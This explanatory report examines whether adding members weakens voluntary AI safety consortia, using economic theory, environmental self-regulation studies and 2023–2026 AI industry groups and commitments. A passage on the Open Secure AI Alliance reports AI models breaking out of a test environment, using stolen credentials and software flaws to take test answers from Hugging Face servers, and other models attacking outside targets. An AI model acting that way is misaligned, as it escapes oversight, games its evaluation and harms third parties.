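# Industry AI safety consortia: does adding members weaken their standards?

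## What a safety consortium does, and what it would mean for growth to weaken it

An AI safety consortium is a voluntary group of organisations, mostly companies, that agree on shared rules or practices to follow when building and releasing AI systems. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, classes this arrangement as self-regulation, in which the participants set the standards and enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms rather than on government.

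Firms have a selfish reason to form such groups. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one hurts the others too. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, treats an industry's reputation as a commons, a resource its firms share. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, other chemical companies' shares also lost value. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. One developer's carelessness could devastate the industry, but most of the loss would fall on its competitors. Each firm is therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from something others pay for, in this case a reputation for safety.

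Many consortia try to recruit more firms, which raises the worry of dilution. Dilution means that growth in membership lowers a standard's written requirements or members' compliance with them. Standards can also weaken for reasons unrelated to growth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. Each company writes its own policy, so no new member voted those changes through.

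### How a voluntary requirement comes about

Standards bodies such as IEEE and ISO write technical rules for others to adopt, and they follow a settled procedure to do it. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* divides this procedure into six stages: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and review. A consortium may work more loosely, but someone in it has to do much the same jobs. A safety rule also needs someone to check whether members follow it, and some consequence for those who don't.

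At the proposal stage, the body decides whether the work is necessary, whether it falls within its remit and whether the resources exist. A new member can propose work or argue that someone else's proposal is out of scope, but its influence depends on its grade of membership. *Standards Governance Structures*, a chapter of a practitioners' guide to standards law, describes a common pattern in which a founding or steering tier approves specifications and controls the organisation's direction, a general tier joins in the technical work, and observers have little or no vote. A few new steering members may therefore change the body's decisions much more than many new observers would.

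Drafting favours early participants. The initial text usually comes from one or two companies that have already built something, and it sets the structure and vocabulary. Later contributors mostly modify and extend it. A firm that joins later will find it hard to replace the approach, but it can still try to change the verbs. IEEE's *Standards development* notes that "shall", "should" and "may" have precisely defined meanings in a standard. Changing "shall" to "should" turns a requirement into a recommendation.

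Many bodies give each company one vote regardless of size, so a new member adds both a vote and another source of objections. ISO committees may go through several drafts until they reach consensus, which means seeking general agreement and trying to resolve objections, but does not always require unanimity. Some firms join in order to object. *Standards Governance Structures* describes incumbents that join a rival effort to delay it by proposing endless amendments and arguing procedural points. A member that contributes nothing technical can do this as well as any other.

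After a rule is published, members still have to adopt it. A member that dislikes the rule can leave, which gives its objections weight during drafting. The last steps are checking compliance and punishing violations, and the available sanctions are limited. According to Lenox, trade associations rely on a mix of their own oversight, outside verification and peer pressure. Antitrust law forbids members to boycott a rival together, and fines would worry the competition authorities. The remaining sanction is expulsion, which a firm can pre-empt by leaving. Each new member adds to the work of checking but also has a stake in catching companies that break the rules.

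Review then starts the cycle again, and earlier growth can cause problems at this stage. Rules of procedure that worked for five companies may not work for fifty. If the consortium is a contract between its members, every party must sign again to change it, so each new member gains a veto over reform.

### Four outcomes that people run together

When someone says that a standard has become weaker, they may mean any of four things.

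Written stringency, or how much the text demands beyond what a firm would do anyway, is hard to measure. *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* separates a rule's scope, its prescriptiveness and the level of performance it requires, and compares two American schemes for certifying well-managed forests. Both became more prescriptive over time, but the scheme founded by the industry association tended to add requirements that cost firms less, many of which may have benefited them. A longer rulebook can therefore be no more stringent by this definition. For AI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria from established risk management. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, so a consortium that copied its members' typical policy would start with a weak standard.

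Coverage is the share of the industry's risky activity that falls under the rule. The number of members is a poor measure of it, because one frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general models of its time) may matter more than a dozen firms that build products on other companies' models. Rewording a rule can also change its coverage, even if the signatories stay the same. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rewording. When seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, the text applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. When eight more signed that September, it applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a firm well behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any obligations for its next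 model. In this case, the revision that came with growth made the text apply to more firms.

Compliance is whether members do what the text requires. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade agreements, likewise distinguishes what states agree to on paper from how they behave, and warns that the two may differ greatly. Wang and colleagues scored the publicly known behaviour of the companies that signed the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The first seven companies averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Apple, which signed in 2024, scored 13.3%, and the average for all sixteen was 53.3%.

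The average is about 16 points lower with the later signatories included, but this reflects who joined and does not by itself show dilution. A consortium's average can fall even if every original member behaves as before and the newcomers behave somewhat better than they would have outside it. The scores cover only the end of 2024, so they cannot show whether any early signatory relaxed its practices because others joined. Some of the commitments also fit the later firms poorly, such as protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at companies that largely do not develop models.

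The fourth outcome is the speed of updating. Standards bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years, and AI Standards Hub expects AI to need more frequent revision. An unchanged rule becomes weaker in effect as AI capabilities rise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one, while a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate *s*, also between zero and one. If a firm races at full speed, the gap between its development and the threshold widens by 1 − *s* per unit of time. A written standard that stays fixed between reviews would be a threshold with *s* equal to zero, so the gap would grow as fast as the technology does.

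### Three positions on growth

On the pessimistic view, a group that needs wide agreement will tend to require no more than its most reluctant member will accept, and recruits may be more reluctant than founders. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties between states. According to Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), they advised starting with the committed few and admitting others only as they become more willing. Their cautionary example was the plan for cleaning up the Mediterranean, which won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping.

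One argument for growth is that a demanding rule does little about firms that never signed it. Finus and Maus, in *Modesty may pay!*, show in a game-theoretic model of environmental treaties that modest targets can attract more countries and make a treaty more successful overall, though still short of the ideal. Growth might also raise standards by letting members learn from each other. By Stelling and colleagues' figures, a company that matched the best peer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Peer pressure might help too, but the evidence for it is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten signatories 40.7%. Membership may have improved those six, or the firms that formed the group may already have been more careful. Cashore and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet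 up' global environmental standards?*, argue that one should judge early choices partly by whether they could trigger a race to the top later.

The third position is that growth has no fixed effect, because the result depends on the rules in place before newcomers arrive. Gilligan makes the sharpest theoretical case for this, showing that the trade-off between breadth and depth follows from assuming that all members must set their policy at the same level. If members can bargain over different levels, as states in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did, admitting a reluctant state no longer lowers the level set for the others. Timing may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears in initial trade agreements, where a large group has very mixed preferences, and expect it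 to be absent from follow-up ones.

A study of more than 200 global environmental treaties lends this position some support. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues found that specific obligations reduced the number of countries that ratified, monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, and offers of assistance raised participation substantially. If firms behave like states, a consortium that wants members will be under pressure to make its obligations vaguer but can keep its auditors. However, the study tests whether a finished text attracts members, so it offers little evidence on how members change a text after they join, which is the question here.

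The other data come from a comparison, reported by Lenox, of four industry programmes covering over 4,000 American companies. At least one programme attracted the more polluting firms, and another attracted the cleaner ones. Economists call the first pattern adverse selection, the tendency of poor performers to join a group to benefit from its reputation. The programmes that avoided it had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. The comparison covers only four programmes, however, and Lenox offers the link to expulsion as a conjecture.

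### A worked illustration, and where the average fails

Suppose protection equals the share of risky activity covered, times stringency (on a scale of 0 to 10), times compliance. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Group | Coverage | Stringency | Compliance | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 8 | 0.90 | 4.3 |
| Large, poor compliance | 0.95 | 5 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
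| Large, good compliance | 0.95 | 5 | 0.95 | 4.5 |

The large group has cut its written demands by more than a third in both rows, so its standard is clearly weaker on paper. The public is worse off only if compliance is below about 0.91. The small group's protection can also decline without adding members. If it never revises its rule and rising capabilities reduce its 8 to an effective 6, its protection drops to 3.2.

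This formula treats safety as an average, in which one firm's extra care makes up for another's neglect. That is true of some harms, but not of a disaster that any one careless firm can cause. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named this the weakest-link case, in which everyone's protection equals the smallest amount that anyone provides.

The ranking in this illustration changes if a stringency of 5 is enough to prevent the disaster, because the risk then depends on how much activity goes on without the safeguards. For the small group that share is 1 − 0.60 × 0.90, or 46%. For the large group it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or about 34%, with poor compliance, and about 10% with good compliance. The large group with poor compliance, which came last on the average, now beats the small one. Raising the small group's stringency from 8 to 10 would not help, because the danger comes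 from firms outside the group and members that ignore its rule. Coverage and compliance therefore both matter more here than in the average, since a member that ignores the rule is as dangerous as a firm that never joined. This result depends heavily on the assumption that 5 is enough. If preventing the disaster takes an 8, the large group's rule would fail even if every firm joined and complied.

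Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* suggests that more AI developers can mean less safety when safety depends on the weakest link, but it does not imply that admitting an existing developer to a consortium makes anyone less safe. The paper compares systems whose reliability depends on total effort with systems that depend on the weakest link, when the people involved face different costs of effort. Under total effort the person with the lowest cost sets the level of reliability, and under the weakest link the person with the highest cost does. Adding people tends to lower the lowest cost in the group and raise the highest, so reliability rises in the first case and falls in the second. The result does not carry over to consortium membership because the people in Varian's model are everyone on whom the system depends, and a developer that joins a consortium was usually building AI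 already.

Gilligan's solution of letting reluctant members accept lower standards works for pollution, where each state's reduction helps the others whatever the rest do. Where the least careful firm determines the outcome, the same solution lowers the standard that matters most.

Incentives are somewhat better in this case than the free-riding argument suggests. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran laboratory experiments in which players moved in turn. They confirmed the prediction that people free ride least when the weakest link sets the result, since nobody can rely on someone else's effort. Varian adds that such situations have many stable outcomes, from no effort up to the most that the least motivated party will accept, and that a legal standard of due care can serve as a focal point for the best of them. A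 consortium's written standard might do the same, provided each firm can see what the others are doing.

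## The AI safety groups and how they have grown

Adding members can weaken only a requirement that already exists, so most of the AI record up to December 2026 cannot show whether growth weakens standards. The AI groups that have grown had no known binding safety requirement, meaning one that a member must meet to stay in the group, when the new members arrived. The groups now preparing such requirements have not yet grown. Claims that recruitment has weakened AI safety standards, or that the standards have held up well under it, therefore rely on evidence from other industries.

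The table covers the main groups but omits older bodies such as the Partnership on AI. A dash means there is little public reporting on that point.

| Group | Members at launch | Latest count | Who may join, and who votes | What binds members, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 4 (July 2023) | 6 (March 2025) | Developers of frontier models with a commitment to safety; votes – | Agreement to share information; penalty – |
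| Agentic AI Foundation | – (December 2025) | 305 (October 2026) | Companies, public bodies and non-profits, in tiers; votes – | Mainly technical standards for interoperability; penalty – |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | About 24 (27 July 2026) | Over 120 (4 August 2026) | – | Incident-sharing scheme, still a draft in August; penalty – |
| White House commitment | 6 (29 September 2026) | 6 (3 December 2026) | – | Four layers of controls and audits; no enforcement mechanism |
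| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | 3 backers | Not launched as of late September 2026 | Undecided | Rules on testing, incidents and auditors planned; powers undecided |

### A small forum and a large foundation

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In their announcement, the founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and are willing to contribute to joint projects. Few companies can meet the first condition, which keeps the group small. "Strong commitment" is too vague to measure, so it is impossible to tell whether the founders relaxed that condition for Amazon or Meta.

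When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum was mainly a place for sharing research and working out good practice, and it had no common safety rule for them to vote down. In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This is the closest thing to a binding requirement that the group is known to have. The agreement is weak evidence in favour of growth, since six companies accepted an obligation that the original four had not. But models had become much more capable by then, and the four founders might well have signed the same agreement on their own.

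The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) is about fifty times larger. It launched in December 2025 and announced the following October that it had 305 members. It develops open standards for AI agents, systems that retrieve data, make payments or otherwise act on someone's behalf.

Most of the Foundation's newcomers hold the lower grades of membership. By its breakdown, 58 organisations joined in the latest quarter, 7 as Gold members, 33 as Silver and 18 as Associates. The Gold entrants include Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada, and one of the Associates is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. These 58 made up nearly a fifth of the membership. If a top tier of members approves the Foundation's specifications, as is common, the new arrivals may have changed very little about who decides.

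The Foundation is also a poor guide to safety rules because most of its work concerns interoperability, or getting different companies' agents to work together. A company has a selfish reason to follow an interoperability standard, since otherwise its agents can't work with other companies' agents. The standard also becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Safety rules don't offer these benefits, so each company is tempted to benefit from others' compliance without complying itself.

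Some of the Foundation's agenda does come close to safety. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, lists three problems that members want standards to solve: how agents prove their identity, how others verify what an agent did, and who is accountable for it. Rules on these points could be burdensome to follow, and the Foundation's 305 members could then disagree about how much to demand. If the Foundation adopts such a rule and keeps recruiting, it will become a much better test of whether adding members weakens standards than it is now.

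### A hundred new members in eight days

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and their customers that works on the security of AI agents, has had the fastest growth on record. It launched on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). If each member had one vote, the founders' share would have dropped from all of the votes to about a fifth in eight days.

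The alliance formed in response to an accident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability. The models had then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 31 July Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

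On 4 August the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for learning from such incidents. Organisations would report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses through a confidential channel. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across its membership, and base its recommendations on what it found. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, led the drafting.

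The hundred or so newcomers had no earlier rule to weaken, because the draft came out on the day SiliconANGLE reported that they had joined. They could have softened it before publication, but they had only a week, and the five lead companies controlled the text. SAFE also seems to offer a channel for reports without requiring anyone to use it, so even if the alliance adopts the draft unchanged, later members may find little to weaken.

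More members could easily make SAFE better. A failure that looks like bad luck at one company may turn out to be common once fifty companies have reported it. But a company may hesitate to describe an embarrassing incident to a group that includes its rivals and customers, and may hesitate more as the group grows. Confidentiality is meant to reduce this fear, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to see which members were reporting anything. Outsiders could therefore measure SAFE's growth much more easily than its members' compliance.

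SAFE's missing members may matter more than its current ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by 4 August, although Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed the kind of incident that the scheme is for. Members did include BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, which can report on the agents they use but can say little about how a frontier model behaved during its developer's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what happened, but as non-members they chose what to disclose.

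The alliance took comments on the draft through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Anyone can therefore compare the August draft with the version the alliance finally adopts and see whether the requirements became weaker, which few consortia make possible. It would still be hard to attribute a change to the new members, because some comments may come from people outside the alliance, and some of the founders may have wanted the same change.

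Growth is not yet an issue for the British group. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes a partnership the government launched in June with BCS, the professional body for computing. Assurance means checking, and showing others, that an AI system or developer meets stated requirements. The consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption, but these aims are not requirements that a member could fail to meet.

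A company that signs a pledge late extends its coverage but, unlike a new consortium member, gains no vote on its contents. In December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed a separate British pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which sets out ten principles for responsible development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations began two months earlier, after King Charles III invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The sponsor of such a pledge can still rewrite the text for latecomers, as the White House did with its 2023 commitments.

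### One White House commitment with two names

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, since the date, the six companies, the four layers of controls and a passage about possibly turning the measures into law one day all match. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), which quotes the text at length.

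The other name can mislead because "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the commitment concerns the frontier models that companies are training and selling now. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general.

Each company is to set up four layers of protection. The first is a set of controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they stop the model from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

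The reporting line to the board addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that hears directly from safety staff would at least make it harder for executives to bury such warnings.

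The commitment is much weaker on how strict the controls must be. The auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and without a common standard, each company decides what they are intended to do. A company with feeble controls that worked as designed would pass. The text therefore requires companies to have a system for checking themselves but sets no shared level of safety.

The signatories did agree to meet regularly and develop standards as models improve. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The first standards, which set a minimum for internal controls, are due by 31 January 2027. (The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list. Elon Musk leads both.) The companies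 will therefore hire auditors a month before there is a common minimum to audit against. The January deadline matters more for the question of growth, because once there is a shared minimum, a later entrant could try to lower it.

Nothing yet compels them to meet either deadline. Duball notes that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who might sit on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the pact was only "a start". Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, but even he regards the pact as a step in the right direction that leaves other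 questions about governing frontier AI unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

The number of companies was the same in December as at the signing, so the commitment provides no evidence yet about whether adding members weakens standards. The text that new members might eventually weaken is only now being written.

### The planned Standards Authority

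Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release, with industry paying most of the cost. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

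The companies originally wanted the government to oversee the new body. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 gives a fuller account in Chinese, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, and attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before it would get further involved.

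By late September, the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The working group was still discussing possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had not yet approached everyone on its list. This is the latest firm news of the project.

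李 lists four planned tasks for the Authority: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spelling out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accrediting independent auditors. The third task could greatly affect how strict the standards are. Companies have made many promises in general terms, and a body that defined what counts as keeping them could make the promises stricter or quietly excuse companies from the harder ones.

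The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt that the Center has the resources to do all the testing frontier models will need. They would add tests to the government's. The group also has not decided how the two bodies would divide the work or what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

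Its membership rules are equally unsettled. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not be included in the first round, but the rules could apply to their models later if they reached the threshold. Avoiding the cost of evaluation would give these developers a short-term advantage, but they might have no part in writing rules that they later have to follow.

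Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says he accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who writes them. Gomez competes with these companies, so both he and they have an obvious interest in the matter. If the three founders used their head start in drafting to require everyone to follow their existing procedures, they would spend nothing to comply, while a smaller rival might have to spend a great deal.

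Opening the Authority to more companies would reduce this danger, though it could also weaken the standards. A new member that asks for a change may want to avoid a useful safety measure, or it may want to remove a requirement that suits only the founders' products. Either change would make the text less demanding on paper. Telling them apart requires knowing what the requirement does for safety, which can't be learned by counting "shall" and "should".

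It is unclear why three of the Frontier Model Forum's founders would build another organisation instead of giving these tasks to the Forum. One possible reason is that the Forum already includes Meta, whose chief executive had opposed the version with government oversight. 李 reports a less flattering explanation from a person who had worked with the Forum, which is that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

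How much anyone can learn from the Authority will depend on whether it writes its rules before or after it recruits more members. If the three companies publish binding rules first, observers will be able to compare the text and the founders' conduct before and after others join. If Meta, Nvidia and the rest join at the drafting stage, any compromise will already be in the first version, and observers will have no earlier text to compare it with.

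The autumn of 2026 offers a rough comparison of this kind. Three companies planned testing before release, incident reporting and accredited auditors. Five days after news of the details came out, the same three signed a much more general one-page agreement at the White House with three others, including the two whose leaders had opposed the government-backed version. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between breadth and depth, because the three-company plan is still just a plan, and ambitious plans are easy to make. Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, also hosted the signing of the wider agreement, so its brevity may owe more to him than to Meta or Nvidia. The minimum standards due in January would make a fairer comparison if the Authority has published its own rules by then.

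## Which firms join early and which join late

A consortium's standard can weaken in practice even if its wording stays the same, because firms that join later may be less willing or able to follow it than the founders were. AI safety consortia are too new to provide much evidence of this, but researchers have used older voluntary environmental programmes to develop a theory of which firms join and to study what late joiners do.

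### What a good name is worth

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) describes a voluntary programme as a club. In economics, a club good is something many people can enjoy at once but a group can withhold from outsiders, such as a golf course. A voluntary programme's club good is its name. Outsiders can infer something about how a firm behaves from its membership, so customers, lenders or regulators may treat members better. Following the programme's rules usually costs a firm far more than any membership fee.

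Strict rules make membership more valuable, because outsiders can infer more about a firm that accepts them, but they also deter firms from joining. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash found that the American government programmes offering members the most relief from environmental regulation tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to how the programmes were designed. Presumably, agencies that offered more relief also asked more of members.

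A larger programme is better known, which helps every member, but if the whole industry belongs, membership no longer identifies the careful firms. Members that ignore the rules damage the programme's reputation for everyone else once outsiders find out, though this may take a while because reputations change slowly. Potoski and Prakash warn that a programme's sponsors could quietly relax the rules after earning a good reputation and continue to profit from it. Firms thinking of joining have the opposite worry, that the sponsors will tighten the rules once leaving has become expensive.

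The economists van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, built a formal model of this theory under the same title. In the model, a firm joins if

p ≥ αθ + c(n)

Here *p* is the extra price customers will pay for a member's product, *θ* is the strictness of the standard, *α* is the cost of each unit of strictness, and *c(n)* is each member's share of the cost of running a club with *n* members. That share falls at first because more firms split the fixed costs, but later rises, for example because a big club is harder to monitor.

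If any firm that meets the standard may join, the club grows until rising costs use up the whole gain from membership, because each entrant ignores the costs it imposes on earlier members. A stricter standard doesn't always shrink such a club. Tightening the rules attracts firms as long as customers value the extra strictness at more than it costs, and deters them beyond that point. A lax standard and a strict one can therefore support clubs of the same size, so a consortium may not need to lower its standard to recruit members.

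The firms in this model are identical, so it can't show which of them would join first. To sort them, the condition needs terms that differ between firms:

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ(θ − eᵢ) + c(n)

*Vᵢ* is the value of the consortium's name to firm *i*, *eᵢ* is the level of care the firm already takes, and *kᵢ* is the cost of raising that level by one unit. A firm that already meets the standard pays only *c(n)*. Firms under heavy public scrutiny get more value from the name, and careful firms pay less to join, so both tend to join early.

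Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consortium's standard has a strictness of 8 and each member pays 1 in running costs. Firm A already operates at 7 and firm B at 2, and each would pay 3 to raise its strictness by one unit. Joining and complying would cost A 4 and B 19. At the launch, critics are watching only A, so being known as a member is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, and only A joins. Later the critics start naming the firms that haven't signed, and being known as a member becomes worth 5 to B. If the consortium enforces its standard, B still stays out because joining would cost more than it is worth. If nobody checks, B can join by paying the 1 in running costs, without spending the 18 needed to meet the standard.

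Enforcement therefore makes members comply and keeps out firms that would join only if they could avoid complying. Only benefits that outsiders don't share give a firm a reason to join. If a consortium persuades a government not to regulate, for example, firms outside it gain just as much as members.

### The utilities that signed after the ceremony

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found a pattern much like firm B's among American electric utilities. The Climate Challenge programme was an agreement between the Department of Energy and the utilities' trade associations to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The industry hoped it would make regulation unnecessary. Each utility that signed set its own commitment for the year 2000 and reported on it annually. It faced no penalty for falling short and could leave at any time.

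The early joiners helped negotiate the programme's rules and signed at an official ceremony in March 1995. The late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998. Of the 132 large investor-owned utilities in the study, 62 joined early, 21 joined late and 49 never joined. Utilities that were going to cut emissions anyway might have been keener to sign, so the analysis had two stages. The first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, given its circumstances in the previous year. The second tested whether those probabilities predicted each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

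Early joiners fit the theory well. They were more likely than other utilities to be among the biggest sellers in their state, to belong to the trade association, and to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They had also invested more in air pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in those controls than the utilities that never signed.

Only the early joiners did better than non-members on emissions. Joining early reduced emissions by an estimated 0.486 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (standard error 0.180). The estimate for late joiners was an increase of 0.194 (standard error 0.223), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There were too few late joiners to rule out a reduction about half as large as the early joiners'. Members as a whole did no better than non-members.

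The direction of the early joiners' result is more believable than its size. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe a typical early joiner going from 0.69 tons to 0.204 and call this a 14.1% decrease. It is a 70% decrease, and 14.1% makes sense only as a yearly average over five years. A 70% cut by 2000 is hard to believe for companies that generated over three-quarters of their electricity from fossil fuels. The second stage also compares emission rates during the programme, not changes since it began, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone signed.

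Public pressure may have persuaded some of the late joiners to sign. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly for failing to join the programme. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that members had promised nearly half of the cuts the United States had pledged in 1992. A utility that signed after that could reasonably think the programme would look like a success whatever the utility itself did.

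Club theory implies that the founders should have objected to members that did nothing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest two reasons why they tolerated them. The founders were too visible to leave without drawing attention, and outsiders seldom checked what members had done, so the idle members did little harm to the group's reputation. The study shows that a growing group can take in members that contribute nothing, but it doesn't show that the newcomers made the founders perform worse. Each utility wrote its own commitment, so there was no common standard for newcomers to lower.

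Open admission doesn't always turn out this way. ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental impact, accepts firms with poor compliance records. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compared nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. After accounting for each facility's earlier record, they estimated that certified facilities complied better with government regulations than they would have without joining. Certification can cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, and outside auditors usually check the result, which would deter a firm that wanted only the certificate. Potoski and Prakash suggest the audits are a likely reason for the improvement but did not test this directly.

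### Sixteen companies and the White House

The most direct evidence from AI comes from the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed that July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored the first group about 24 points higher on average than the second, with Apple far behind both.

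The researchers used only evidence that the companies had published. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vaguely worded.

The September average of 44.6% is based on the scores in the paper's full table of indicators, which are 47% for Palantir and 40% for Scale AI. The paper's text gives both companies 36.7%, which would lower the average to 42.9%. Palantir's two scores differ by three indicators, the same number that cover the security of model weights, where the company gets no marks in the text but full marks in the table. The gap between the two groups is about 25 points with either set of scores.

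Companies that signed later complied less, but signing date overlaps almost entirely with type of company. Six of the seven July signers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which were also the six highest scorers. The seventh, Inflection, was the only early signer outside the Forum, and it scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company can't settle the matter, but its score suggests that being a large frontier developer matters more for compliance than signing early.

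Companies also earned a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies met this indicator, largely because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. Removing it narrows the gap between members and the other signatories only from about 34 points to 32.

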